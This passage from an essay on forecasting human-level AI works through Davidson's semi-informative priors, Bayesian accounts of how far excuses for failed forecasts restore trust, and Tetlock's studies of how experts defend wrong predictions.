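Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, built such a model. He imagines someone who goes into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference, and hears only how much effort goes into AI each year and whether anyone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI) yet. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. The cost condition makes this a stricter target than human-level AI.

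In the simplest model, each year of research is a trial that might produce AGI. The chance of success is the same in every trial but unknown, so each failure is evidence that it is low. Under a rule worked out by the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the next trial after n failures and no successes has a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. This gives the first year a 50% chance of producing AGI, which is absurdly high for an ambitious research project, and the first ten years a 91% chance.

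Davidson therefore replaces Laplace's 50% with a first-trial probability, p, that the forecaster has to justify from other evidence. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 1/p). To get the chance that the next m trials all fail, one multiplies their separate chances of failure. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves:

chance of no success in the next m trials = (n + 1/p − 1) / (n + m + 1/p − 1)

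The quantity 1/p − 1 is the number of trials within which the forecaster initially gave success a 50% chance. Someone with a p of 1/100, for example, started with a median wait of 99 years. The formula adds each year of failure to that wait, so a person who started with a median wait of 9 years and then saw 70 years of failure now makes the same forecast as a newcomer whose median wait is 79 years.

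Seventy years have passed since 1956, so n is 70. For the chance of success within the next ten years, m is 10. If p is 1/100, that chance has fallen from 9.2% (1 − 99/109) before any failures to 5.6% (1 − 169/179) now. If p is 1/10, it has fallen from 53% (1 − 9/19) to 11% (1 − 79/89).

| First-year chance (p) | Median wait expected at the start | Ten-year chance at the start | Ten-year chance after 70 failures |
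|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 9 years | 53% | 11% |
| 1/21 | 20 years | 33% | 10% |
| 1/100 | 99 years | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 299 years | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 999 years | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Past failures lower a forecast most when the forecaster expected success soon. After 70 years of failure, a forecaster who expected to wait nine years sees her probability of success within the next ten years fall by about four-fifths. The probability barely changes for one who expected to wait 999 years, because 70 years of failure is what he expected. The second row roughly matches Good's view in 1959, when he guessed 20 years.

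So a sceptic who now gives AGI a 1% chance in the next ten years can't have reached that figure from the past failures alone. He must have thought from the outset that AGI would take many centuries, and he needs a reason for that. Davidson similarly says that the failures up to 2020 could at most justify lowering the probability of AGI by 2036 to somewhat below 5%.

The arithmetic also applies to forecasts of failure. Someone who gave AI progress a one-in-three chance of stalling each year, and then saw ten years without a stall, should now put the chance for next year at one in thirteen.

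Davidson estimates p from four reference classes and calls all the resulting arguments fairly weak. He thinks the most relevant class is ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He lists 11 past achievements of science and technology, with a median completion time of 75 years, but lowers his estimate because the list contains only successes. Famous mathematical conjectures have the best data, which suggest that an open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year, though he doubts that building AGI is much like proving a theorem. Technologies that transformed work and society put an upper limit on p because they have been very rare. The technologies that researchers are trying to build now also put an upper limit on it, because only a few are likely to succeed soon. His range for p is 1/1000 to 1/100, and his best guess is 1/300.

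The size of the loss also depends on how sure the forecaster was about p. Under Davidson's standard setting, a forecaster's estimate falls from 1/100 to 1/150 after 50 failures. Someone with very good evidence about the difficulty might fall only to 1/105. Someone who thought AGI would be either very easy or very hard could fall to 1/600, because the failures would have ruled out "very easy".

Failures also shift trust from optimistic forecasters to pessimistic ones. If someone in 1956 had given equal weight to first-year chances of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000, the failures up to 2020 would have cut the weight on 1/10 from a third to 7% and raised the weight on 1/1000 from a third to 56%.

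A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explainer for Davidson's work, calls the model useless, arguing that there was never a clear-cut "first trial" with a sensible probability. Davidson can partly answer this, because a forecaster can start from how long she expected to wait and calculate p from that. It then makes little difference whether a trial lasts a month or a year.

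A more serious problem is that the model takes into account only whether AGI exists, so a year in which AI systems improved enormously counts as the same failure as a year in which nothing happened. Davidson deliberately left out evidence of progress because he wanted a starting point that other evidence could then change. The percentages in the table therefore measure the effect of past failure and are not forecasts for the next ten years.

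The model also treats success as equally likely in 1957 and 2026. Davidson tried a version in which AGI needs several independent achievements, so early success is very unlikely and early failure is less informative. He kept the chance of success in the first hundred years the same. With his best guess for p, the original model gave a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. Requiring two achievements raised it to 5.4%, and requiring a hundred raised it to 6.9%.

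### Counting compute instead of years

A calendar year is an odd unit for research, since far more people work on AI now than in 1956, and with far better machines. So Davidson also counts trials in research effort and in compute. His central estimates for AGI by 2036 were 4% counting years, 8% counting research effort and 15% counting compute.

When trials are measured by research effort, each trial is a 1% increase in the combined years researchers have worked on AI. Davidson sets the chance per trial so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the long-run average for American research, would get the same answer as before. He assumed AI research was growing at about 11% a year, so each calendar year counts as roughly two and a half ordinary years of trials. The 64 years up to 2020 then count as about 159, and the 16 years from 2020 to 2036 count as about 40. With a p of 1/300, the formula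 gives 40/(159 + 40 + 299), or 8%.

Without the failures, the forecast would have been nearly 12%, so they lower it by about a third. When Davidson counts calendar years instead, they lower it by only a sixth, from 5.1% to 4.2%. The first forecast is still higher despite the failures, because the coming years contain so many more trials.

For compute, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount ever used to develop one AI system. Davidson used results from an image recognition test to convert between compute and research effort. Over seven years, better methods had cut the compute needed for a given score 44-fold, or between five and six halvings, while total research effort had roughly doubled. So he treated five doublings of compute as equivalent to one doubling of research effort. With a p of 1/300, this gives 7% if the largest system of 2036 uses $100 million of compute and 13% if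 it uses $100 billion. He reached 15% after adding estimates based on the human brain and on evolution.

This method counts the early failures heavily, even though early computers were very weak. Its formula uses percentage increases in compute, and compute grew very fast in percentage terms even when there was little of it. At Davidson's exchange rate, the period up to 2020 counts as about 190 ordinary years of failed trials.

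The explanation for past failures affects a different input, the year from which failures start to count. Davidson mainly uses 1956, but he also considers 2000, about when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. Starting the count in 2000 assumes that earlier attempts had almost no chance of success and so reveal almost nothing about how hard AGI is. This assumption reflects Moravec's explanation that early computers were too weak. Davidson gives the 2000 start half the weight in his compute estimate.

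Counting from 2000 leaves 26 failed years instead of 70. For a forecaster with a p of 1/10, the formula then gives a 22% chance of success in the next ten years, up from 11%. The chance doesn't return to 53%, because the failures since 2000 can't be blamed on weak computers. For a forecaster with a p of 1/100, it rises from 5.6% to 7.4%, and for one with a p of 1/1000 it hardly changes. When Davidson counts research effort, the late start also raises his high estimate for 2036, from 15% to 25%.

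So a good explanation matters most to people who were already confident, and they also have the strongest motive to accept one. A forecaster also risks counting the explanation twice. If she counts failures only from 2000 because early computers were too weak, she has already removed 44 years of failure from her calculation. Her result then already reflects that weakness, so she can't cite it as a further reason to trust the result.

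### Discarded theories and better methods

The modern debate over the pessimistic induction, the argument that today's theories will probably be discarded as earlier ones were, began with Larry Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981). Laudan listed a dozen once-successful theories that scientists later abandoned, including phlogiston, the idea that heat is a fluid called caloric, and the ether that was supposed to carry light. He suggested that for every successful theory we still accept, historians could find about six that we have rejected.

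Failed AI forecasts are in one way easier to criticize than the failed scientific theories Laudan discussed. Those theories had earned their reputations, and caloric theory even helped Laplace correct Newton's figure for the speed of sound. Most of the failed AI forecasts had no comparable successes, so a critic has less to explain.

Defenders of current science answer, as Roush does, that today's methods differ from the old ones in ways that matter. Ludwig Fahrbach adds that scientific work has grown exponentially, so most of it is recent, and that the best theories have survived all this new testing. Laudan's examples come mostly from the much smaller body of earlier work.

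K. Brad Wray replied in 2013 that earlier generations could have made Fahrbach's argument too. Science was already growing exponentially in their day, so they could have said that most research was recent and that their best theories had survived it. Scientists later rejected many of those theories. Wray concludes that Fahrbach hasn't found a difference that matters between today's theories and earlier ones.

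The claim that computers are much faster now fails Wray's test. The claim that an affordable computer now matches the brain does better, because nobody could have truthfully said so until about 2000. But it depends on an estimate of how much computing the brain does, and on the assumption that matching that amount is what matters. Simon and Newell also had a threshold, and they believed computers had already passed it.

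Kyle Stanford's objection, in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), is that scientists have repeatedly settled on the best theory they could think of while missing others that fitted their evidence equally well. Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann all did this with heredity. Better instruments help scientists choose among the theories they have thought of, but do little to help them think of others. Stanford has since argued that modern funding and peer review may make scientists less adventurous.

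AI forecasters face the same difficulty with obstacles. Someone who blames the old failures on a lack of compute is naming an obstacle that is easy to see in hindsight. Most forecasters in 1957 had no idea how much common sense a program would need, and they would not have learned this from a faster computer until they tried to use it. Today's forecasters may be missing something just as large. Their best protection is to point to what AI systems can already do, since no undiscovered obstacle can prevent a task that a machine already performs. For other tasks, they still rely on their own lists of what is missing.

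## How much trust can an explanation restore?

Duhem pointed out that a failed prediction doesn't show which of the assumptions behind it was wrong, which philosophers call the Duhem-Quine problem. He was writing only about physics, and he also noticed that a physicist who blames one assumption is implicitly accepting all the others, so the physicist's verdict is only as good as his confidence in them. The philosopher W. V. Quine went further in 1951. As Gershman recounts in *How to never be wrong* (2018), Quine thought that people could revise any belief after a surprise, even one in mathematics or logic, and so had a lot of freedom in choosing what to change. An AI forecaster could use that freedom to keep her central claim through any number of failures by giving up an assumption about computers or funding each time. Probability theory allows this, but it also shows what she loses by doing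 it.

### Dividing the blame

Strevens (2001), in *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses*, worked out how far the failure of a prediction (d) should lower confidence in a central claim (h) when the prediction also relied on an auxiliary assumption (a). For an AI forecast, h could be that the method would produce human-level AI if it had enough compute, and a could be that enough compute will arrive in time. If both are true, human-level AI arrives by the forecast date.

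Strevens assumes that the failure affects h only by showing that h and a are not both true. In other words, the failure is impossible if both are true, and equally probable in every other case. The new probability of h is then its probability given that at least one of the two is false. To find it, take the probability that h is true and a is false, which is P(h)(1 − P(a|h)), where P(a|h) means the probability of a if h is true. Then divide by the probability that h and a are not both true, which is 1 − P(a|h)P(h):

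P(h|d) = P(h)(1 − P(a|h)) / (1 − P(a|h)P(h))

Suppose 50 of 100 forecasters have a sound method, and each of the 100 has a 90% chance of getting enough compute, whether or not their method is sound. Then 45 have both, and their forecasts come true. The other 55 forecasts fail, and only five of those forecasters have a sound method. So someone who gave a forecaster's method a 50% chance of being sound should lower that to 5/55, or about 9%, after seeing the forecast fail.

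If the chance of enough compute was only 30%, 15 of 100 forecasts come true and 85 fail. Of the 85 forecasters who fail, 35 have a sound method, so trust falls only to 0.41.

| Chance given beforehand that enough compute would arrive | Chance that the forecast would come true | Trust in the method after the forecast fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
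| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.41 |

A forecaster who always doubted that enough compute would be available therefore keeps most of her listeners' trust. But she should also have given her date no more than a 15% chance. She can't confidently announce a date and then, after it passes, say that computers were always likely to be too slow. To judge how much of the failure to blame on the compute assumption, a listener should check what she said about compute before the deadline.

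Wilcox (2023), in *Ad hocness, accommodation and consilience*, describes the general pattern as a trade-off. Adding an assumption to a claim can make awkward evidence much more probable, but the claim and the assumption together are nearly always less probable than the claim alone. One of his examples is a creationist who believes the earth is 12,000 years old and says that God buried the dinosaur fossils to test people's faith. That accounts perfectly for the fossils, but it was very improbable to begin with. Similarly, in the first row of the table, "the method is sound but compute was short" accounts perfectly for the failure, but its probability beforehand was only 0.05, compared with 0.5 for the method being unsound.

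### When the excuse is true

Suppose new evidence, such as records of how fast the available computers were, shows that compute really was short. Among the 100 forecasters with a 90% chance of enough compute, ten didn't get it, and five of those have a sound method, so trust returns from 0.09 to 0.5. If the chance was 30%, 70 didn't get it and 35 of those have a sound method, so trust again returns to 0.5. It goes no higher in either case, because a forecaster without enough compute would have failed whether or not her method was sound.

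As with the builder and the tile strike, the confirmed excuse only removes a reason for doubt. Nobody has yet tested the method.

Even a full return to 0.5 requires the compute shortage to be unrelated to whether the method is sound. Compute can fall short because computers improve more slowly than the forecaster expected, or because the task needs far more compute than she thought. A forecaster who understands AI well can still be wrong about how fast computers will improve. But if she underestimated how much compute the task needs, she may have misunderstood the task itself. Simon and Newell thought any large, fast computer of the 1950s would be enough, so if they lacked compute, they were wrong about the task.

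Suppose such a shortage happens to 10% of forecasters with sound methods and 40% of those with unsound ones. Confirming the shortage then has a likelihood ratio of 1/4 for sound versus unsound methods, so a listener who gave the forecaster's methods a 50% chance of being sound now gives them 20%, even though the excuse is true.

Evidence about the past is often incomplete, so a listener may be only fairly sure that compute was short. Dellsén's *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (2025) sets out a rule for this situation, proposed by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. The listener works out how much he would trust the method if he were certain that compute was short, and how much if he were certain that it wasn't. He then averages the two figures, weighting each by how probable he thinks that case is. In this example, he should trust the method at 0.5 if an unrelated shortage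 was real, and at zero if compute was sufficient, because then the failed forecast refutes the method. His trust should therefore be half his confidence in the shortage, which is 0.4 if he is 80% sure of it and 0.25 if he is 50% sure.

### When the excuse is only plausible

Most listeners have only the forecaster's word that the shortage happened. Her word is some evidence, since a forecaster with a sound method may be better at working out what went wrong. But intelligent people can usually produce a plausible explanation for a failure, whatever caused it.

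Suppose that after a failed forecast, the odds that the forecaster's method is sound are 1 to 10. Suppose also that 95% of forecasters with sound methods come up with a plausible explanation for a failure, and so do 80% of those with unsound methods. A plausible explanation then has a likelihood ratio of 95/80, or about 1.19. It raises the odds to 1.19 to 10, so trust, measured as the probability that the method is sound, rises from about 0.09 to 0.11.

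To bring trust back to 0.5, the explanation would need a likelihood ratio of 10. If 95% of sound forecasters could offer it, fewer than 10% of unsound ones would have to be able to. Fluency and technical detail are unlikely to separate the two groups that well. An explanation that other people can check has a better chance, because checking will often expose a false excuse, such as a shortage that never happened.

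On the same figures, a missing explanation lowers trust more than a plausible one raises it. Only 5% of sound forecasters fail to produce an explanation, compared with 20% of unsound forecasters, so the lack of one has a likelihood ratio of 1/4 and lowers trust from 0.09 to 0.02. This helps explain why forecasters feel obliged to offer an explanation.

### The cost of repeated excuses

Suppose a forecaster misses three deadlines and blames a different obstacle each time: a shortage of compute, then of data, then of money. Beforehand, each obstacle had a 0.3 chance of stopping her. If the three are independent, the chance of all three happening is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027.

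A sound method would have had a 30% chance of missing each deadline, while an unsound one would have missed them all. Each miss therefore multiplies the odds that the method is sound by 0.3. A listener who started with a 0.5 probability that the method is sound would lower it to 0.23 after one miss, 0.08 after two and 0.03 after three.

If the forecaster can prove that all three obstacles were real and unrelated to her method, trust in the method returns to 0.5, just as it would after one proven excuse. But three proven excuses should also make a listener doubt her next date. She gave each obstacle a 30% chance. If the true chance was 80%, all three would occur about half the time (0.512), which is about 19 times as often as if her estimate had been correct. The simplest conclusion is that she underestimates obstacles, so her next date is probably too early even if she is right about how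 to build AI.

She might answer that a single long shortage caused all three misses. That would make the chance of all three 0.3 rather than 0.027, because only one unlikely thing had to happen. But then the shortage was already under way when she made her second and third forecasts, and she has to explain why she didn't allow for it.

The same problem applies to a sceptic who keeps predicting that AI progress is about to stop. He might blame his first error on a surprise investment boom, his second on an unexpected new technique and his third on a lucky choice of tests. Each excuse may be true, but it may still be very unlikely that all three are.

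### Neptune and Vulcan

So far, a true excuse has at best restored trust to its original level. The discovery of Neptune, however, raised trust in Newton's mechanics above its original level. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used the same reasoning to predict both Neptune and Vulcan, a planet that does not exist.

By 1845 Le Verrier and the English astronomer John Couch Adams had separately calculated that an unknown planet could explain the orbit of Uranus. Le Verrier also worked out where and when observers could see it. He turned to Mercury in 1859. Gershman notes that many astronomers reported seeing Vulcan and Le Verrier died convinced it existed.

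Nobody could have known that Neptune was real and Vulcan wasn't until observers looked for them. Each explanation proposed an unseen planet to save the same theory, and at first the only evidence for either planet was the odd orbit it was meant to explain. If anything, Vulcan had more in its favor at the start, because the same kind of explanation had just worked for Neptune. Philosophers don't even agree on whether to call both explanations ad hoc. Gershman counts Neptune as a classic ad hoc hypothesis that happened to be right, while Wilcox keeps the term for explanations that fail.

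The discovery of Neptune supported Newton's mechanics more than proof of a compute shortage would support an AI method. Wilcox imagines that Le Verrier gave the mechanics a probability of 0.8 before he learned that Uranus had strayed from its predicted orbit and 0.9 after Neptune was discovered, so he ended up more confident than if Uranus had moved as predicted. His confidence could rise because he had used Newton's laws to calculate where Neptune would be. An AI forecaster who proves that computers were slow in 1970 hasn't used her theory of AI to predict anything. To gain similar support, she would have to use it to predict what machines will be able to do once they have a certain amount of compute, and be right about something her critics didn't expect.

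Some explanations can't be tested in this way, because their inventors fit them to the size of the failure. Gershman's example is the ether, the substance that physicists once thought carried light. In the late nineteenth century, experiments by Albert Michelson and Edward Morley seemed to contradict the theory. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz then proposed that the ether had electrical effects of exactly the right strength to produce those results. The philosopher Karl Popper complained that this "merely served to restore agreement between theory and experiment". An AI forecaster would be doing something similar if, after every failure, she raised her estimate of the compute required to just above the amount now available. No failure could then count against her method, because she could always blame a shortage of compute.

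### Theories that explain every failure

Popper's remedy was to ask people to say in advance what would make them give up their theory. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, in his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), thought this would condemn good scientists along with bad ones. Scientists have "thick skins", he said, and a follower of Newton would have had as much trouble as some Marxists in naming an observation that would make him give up his theory. Newton's theory couldn't properly explain the motion of the moon when he published it.

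Lakatos therefore judged whole research programmes, which may each include many successive theories. A programme has a "hard core", much like a forecaster's central claim, and a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses that scientists adjust when something goes wrong. Adjusting the belt is normal, but in a progressive programme the work also leads to surprising new predictions, some of which come true. Edmond Halley, for instance, used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, which came back on schedule after both men had died. In a degenerating programme, people adjust the belt only to fit facts they already know.

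Lakatos's main example of a degenerating programme was Marxism. Marxists had predicted that workers would become absolutely poorer, that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrially developed society, and that there would be no conflicts of interest between socialist countries. Instead, living standards rose, the revolution came in industrially backward Russia, and the Soviet Union and China fell out. Marxists had an explanation for each failure, including a theory of imperialism to account for the rising living standards. Lakatos objected that they had "cooked up" all their explanations after the event, and that Marxism had never successfully predicted a startling new fact.

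Lakatos's verdict on Marxism is sweeping, and a Marxist would surely dispute the word "never". But his complaint could stand even if the Marxists' explanations were true. Russia may well have had a revolution for the reasons they gave. Lakatos wanted to know whether those reasons had helped anyone predict the next surprise.

We can apply the same test to AI forecasters who explain old failures. Moravec's explanation at least implied that faster machines would bring progress. An explanation that implied nothing about future machines would have fitted the past just as well but been much less useful.

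Lakatos sets no deadline for a programme to succeed, however. He said new programmes may need decades to make successful predictions, and that a scientist can honestly stay with a degenerating programme and try to improve it, so long as the record stays public. A forecaster with a poor record can always ask for more time on those terms. Lakatos's test is therefore better for comparing two rival explanations than for deciding when to abandon one.

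### Fitting the past

Lakatos preferred predictions to explanations of known facts, but it isn't obvious that the order of theory and fact should matter. The fact is the same whether a theorist learned it before or after forming her theory. Philosophers have long argued about this under the heading of prediction and accommodation.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), the early literature called a consequence of a theory a prediction if nobody had verified it when the theory was constructed, and an accommodation if somebody had. Dellsén and most other recent writers instead say that a theory accommodates a fact if its author designed it to fit that fact, and predicts the fact if it fits without having been designed to. Mercury is again the standard example. Astronomers had known about its strange orbit for decades when Einstein published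 general relativity, but he doesn't seem to have used the orbit to construct the theory, so on the newer definition general relativity predicted it.

The definition of a prediction matters when someone reruns an old forecasting model with actual inputs. Because the outcome is already known, a rerun can't produce a prediction under the older definition, but it can under the newer one if nobody changes anything else in the model to get the right answer. The rerun is a real test if someone corrects the rate of algorithmic progress using independent data and leaves the rest of the model alone, but not if she tries several corrections and keeps the one that gives the right date.

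Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest why the difference matters. A theory overfits when it fits the noise in its data along with the underlying pattern. A curve with enough bends can pass through any ten points on a graph, but it will usually be a bad guide to the eleventh. Successfully predicting a new observation gives some assurance that the theorist hasn't overfitted. On their view, accommodation is a bad method only when the theorist takes no precautions against overfitting.

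An explanation of past forecasting failures can overfit. Suppose a forecaster explains five missed deadlines with five separate causes. Her account is bound to fit, since she could have found a cause for any five misses, so it helps her very little in judging a sixth deadline. If she explains all five with a single cause, such as weak computers, she takes a bigger risk, because any of the five might not fit.

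One precaution is to choose the explanation using only part of the record. A forecaster could study the failures from before 1980, settle on a cause, and then check whether it also separates later successes from failures. She would have to do this without knowing the later cases well, which is difficult when the cases are few and famous.

Fitting an explanation to the past still has some value. Dellsén considers a theory that has made many successful predictions and that its author then modifies to fit one more observation. If only predictions counted, the new version would have no support, since its author designed it to fit the whole record. Absurdly, the old version would keep its support even though it doesn't fit the latest observation. A forecaster who corrects her model after a miss should likewise keep credit for what the old model got right.

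Dellsén also points out an advantage of accommodation. A scientist who already has a theory may be tempted to bend the data to fit it, sometimes without realising. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, and more than 40 French scientists then reported seeing its effects, although N-rays don't exist. A scientist who collects the data first and builds the theory afterwards has no theory to protect while collecting the data.

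The sightings of Vulcan seem to have the same problem, since observers were searching for a planet that a famous astronomer had told them to expect. A forecaster who publicly blames past failures on a shortage of compute, and then looks for evidence of that shortage, is in a similar position. Evidence that people gathered for other reasons, such as old records of computer speeds, is safer.

The November 2026 paper *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* extends this debate to AI systems and examines when a system's output counts as a prediction. It treats the distinction between prediction and accommodation as a way to tell an ad hoc rescue from genuine confirmation. This distinction is easiest to apply to explanations of failed forecasts when someone recorded how the explanation was developed. Without a record, a listener can't know how many other explanations the forecaster tried first.

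### Can anyone calculate the blame?

Some philosophers doubt that formulas like Strevens's can settle who or what is at fault. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that his simplifying assumption is much stronger than it looks. It requires the failure to bear on the central claim only by showing that the claim and the assumption tested with it can't both be true, and real failures usually bear on the claim in other ways too.

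Their objection is a good one for AI forecasts. Strevens's formula treats failure as impossible if the method is sound and enough compute arrives, but such a project could still be late for other reasons. If trust starts at 0.5 and there was a 20% chance of such a delay, a failure lowers trust to 0.22, instead of the formula's 0.09, for a forecaster who was 90% sure of getting the compute. For one who was only 30% sure, it lowers trust to 0.43 instead of 0.41. The formula therefore lowers trust the most, and is least reliable, for forecasters who were confident that the compute would arrive.

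The details of a failure can also point to its cause. Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, discusses a case that the philosopher Jon Dorling analysed. Astronomers used Newton's theory to calculate how the moon's motion gradually speeds up, assuming that friction from the tides was too weak to matter, and their answer disagreed with observation. Dorling gave the theory a prior probability of 0.9 and the assumption 0.6. With those figures, Strevens's formula lowers the theory's probability to 0.78 and the assumption's to 0.13.

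Dorling also judged that the observed figure was 50 times as probable if tidal friction mattered as if the assumption about tides was right and Newton's theory was wrong. The theory's probability then stays at 0.897, almost where it started, and the assumption's falls to 0.003. An explanation of the particular way a forecast failed can thus protect the central claim much better than one that explains only why it failed at all. If early AI programs solved small problems and broke down only as the problems got bigger, for instance, weak computers might make that pattern much more probable than a mistaken theory of intelligence would.

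Strevens acknowledged that his formula doesn't hold when the evidence bears on the central claim in other ways, and Gershman thinks such cases are probably rare. With AI forecasts it is safer to expect them, though they may be rare in tidy examples from physics. We can handle them by estimating how probable the failure was under each combination of method (sound or unsound) and compute (enough or too little), then applying Bayes' rule directly. The limit on restored trust holds even without Strevens's formula. If a compute shortage unrelated to the method's soundness would have stopped sound and unsound methods alike, confirming the shortage returns trust only to 0.5.

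Mayo raises a more basic objection. If the theory and the assumption swap the figures Dorling gave them, the same calculation counts against Newton's theory instead of the assumption. She thinks the method can be used to reconstruct any verdict scientists reached, but can't be used to decide which verdict they should reach. The same problem can easily arise with AI forecasts. Suppose an enthusiast gives a forecasting method a 0.9 probability of being right, a sceptic gives it 0.2, and both give the expected compute a 0.6 chance of arriving. After the forecast fails, Strevens's formula lowers the enthusiast's probability to 0.78 and the sceptic's to 0.09. Both have applied the formula correctly, but they still disagree about what the failure means. Gershman uses the same arithmetic to argue that people can resist refutation without being irrational.

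Mayo wants each assumption tested separately, with a test it would very probably fail if it were false. She distinguishes between having evidence that an assumption was wrong and being unable to rule that out. If a forecaster can show only that there might have been too little compute, then on Mayo's account nobody has grounds to blame either the method or the lack of compute.

Her example is the solar eclipse of 1919, when astronomers measured how far the sun's gravity bends starlight. One set of results disagreed with Einstein's prediction, and the British astronomer Arthur Eddington blamed distortion in a mirror. Eddington was known to favour Einstein's theory, which made supporters of Newton more suspicious of his excuse. He and others responded with a detailed analysis of the data that implicated the mirror. It persuaded most people, whatever they thought of Einstein's theory, because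 the evidence of distortion didn't depend on whether Einstein was right.

A defender of the formula can accept nearly all of this. On the figures used here, a failed forecast and a plausible excuse left trust at 0.11, and only independent evidence of the shortage, which is what Mayo asks for, brought it back to 0.5. The formula adds a check on consistency, since a forecaster who says the shortage was always likely also has to accept that her date was never likely. But it can't supply the starting figures, and two people who start with very different ones may need a lot of evidence before they agree.

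Sober shares Mayo's dislike of starting probabilities that are only personal opinion, and shows that evidence can sometimes divide the blame without them. In his example, a man called Newman takes a tuberculosis test that came from one of two companies, and nobody knows which. Each company has tried its kit on 1,000 people with the disease and 1,000 without it. One kit gave a positive result for 997 of those with tuberculosis and 2 of those without it, and the other for 990 and 5 respectively.

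Newman's positive test is strong evidence that he has tuberculosis, whichever kit he used. A positive result is 498 times as probable if he has the disease as if he doesn't with the first kit, and 198 times with the second. But the result is very poor evidence about which kit he used. If he has the disease, the probabilities of a positive result with the first and second kits are in the ratio 997 to 990. If he doesn't, the ratio is 2 to 5. So a single result can be strong evidence about one assumption and very weak evidence about another, and Sober can show this without assuming how common tuberculosis is or which kit was more likely.

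He can do this because the companies had tested their kits on 2,000 people whose condition they already knew. Nobody has run a thousand AI projects with sound methods and a thousand with unsound ones to see how often each kind fails when compute is plentiful. For now, forecasters have to estimate those rates from a few historical cases and from experiments on smaller problems.

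## How reliable are people's explanations of their own wrong forecasts?

A plausible explanation of a failed forecast means little if nearly everyone who fails can produce one. So it helps to know how readily people come up with one, and whether they judge events the same way when their forecasts come true. Psychologists have studied this mostly with political experts and students with essays due.

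### What experts say after a miss

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began scoring political forecasts because debate never seemed to settle who had been right. During the Cold War, according to a Long Now Foundation (2007) summary of one of his talks, liberals were sure Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot and conservatives were sure the Soviet Union was permanent. Tetlock called this an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure" because the experts got no feedback that would correct them.

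Philip Tetlock published an early test in 1998, as the second study in *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses*. He had asked specialists on countries such as the Soviet Union, South Africa and Canada what would happen there over the next five years, and how confident they were. Once the five years had passed, he asked how far they agreed with several defences of a failed forecast, such as that the predicted outcome had almost happened, that it would still happen later, or that politics was too unpredictable for one outcome to prove much.

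Experts whose forecasts had failed agreed with these defences more than experts whose forecasts had come true did. The "almost right" defence appealed most to those who scored high on a measure of the need for simplicity and definite answers.

Suppose an expert predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would stay in power. He could defend his forecast by saying that the hardliners who detained Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 nearly succeeded in taking over. But whether they nearly succeeded can't depend on what an expert had predicted. If the experts who were wrong think the coup nearly succeeded and those who were right don't, at least one group is letting its forecast, or the theory behind it, affect its reading of events.

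Some near misses are real, though. In Quebec's 1995 referendum, 49.4% voted for sovereignty, so anyone who had predicted the break-up of Canada could fairly say it had been close. The narrow result also gave those who had predicted that Canada would hold together reason to be less sure of their theories. Tetlock's first study in the same paper found that experts tended to reject claims that history had nearly gone another way when those claims threatened their own theories.

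Tetlock's results therefore show that experts use the defence selectively, but they can't show that any particular use of it is false. In Quebec's case, readers can check the defence against the vote count.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

Tetlock's larger study, published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*, ran for almost 20 years. The experts typically had a doctorate and about 12 years of experience. For each question they divided their confidence among three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election.

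By then Tetlock had a list of seven defences. Besides the three from 1998, experts said that the test was flawed, that an unlikely outside shock had upset everything, that they had been unlucky, or that they had made "the right mistake". He saw the same habits in the argument over the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which he describes in the book's opening chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*. Supporters of the invasion had predicted that Iraq would prove to have weapons of mass destruction. When none turned up, some urged patience, some said that the weapons had gone to Syria, and others said that it had been prudent to overestimate Saddam Hussein, given what people knew at the time.

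That last defence may be sincere, but a forecaster who deliberately leans towards the safer error isn't giving her best estimate, and listeners should correct her next forecast for the same lean. The same applies to a forecaster who names an early date for human-level AI because she thinks it is safer to prepare too soon than too late.

A claim of bad luck is easier to check across many forecasts than for a single one. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock says that when experts were 90% confident of something, it happened about 70% of the time. About 30 in every 100 such forecasts therefore failed, when 90% confidence implies only about ten failures. Bad luck could explain about a third of the failures, and overconfidence must explain the rest.

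The experts differed most in how they thought. Tetlock borrowed two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin: hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and foxes, who know many small things and distrust grand theories. Foxes made better forecasts, and hedgehogs relied more on the defences after serious mistakes.

Tetlock also measured how far experts changed their minds. Before an outcome was known, they estimated its probability twice, once assuming their own view of the situation was right and once assuming a rival view was right. Bayes' rule uses those estimates to calculate how much their confidence should change once they learn what happened. According to LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, hedgehogs who had been wrong made 19% of the required change and foxes made 59%. After being right, hedgehogs made 80% and foxes 60%. Both groups changed their confidence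 too little, but only hedgehogs changed it much less after being wrong than after being right.

Forecasters who update more readily after successes than after failures can grow more confident even when they are right only half the time. Suppose a fox and a hedgehog each start out 50% confident in their theories, and that a successful forecast should triple the odds that the theory is true, while a failed one should cut those odds to a third. After one success and one failure, in that order, Bayes' rule returns both to 50%. At the updating rates Tetlock measured, the fox ends at 49% and the hedgehog at 65%.

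### Giving the excuses credit

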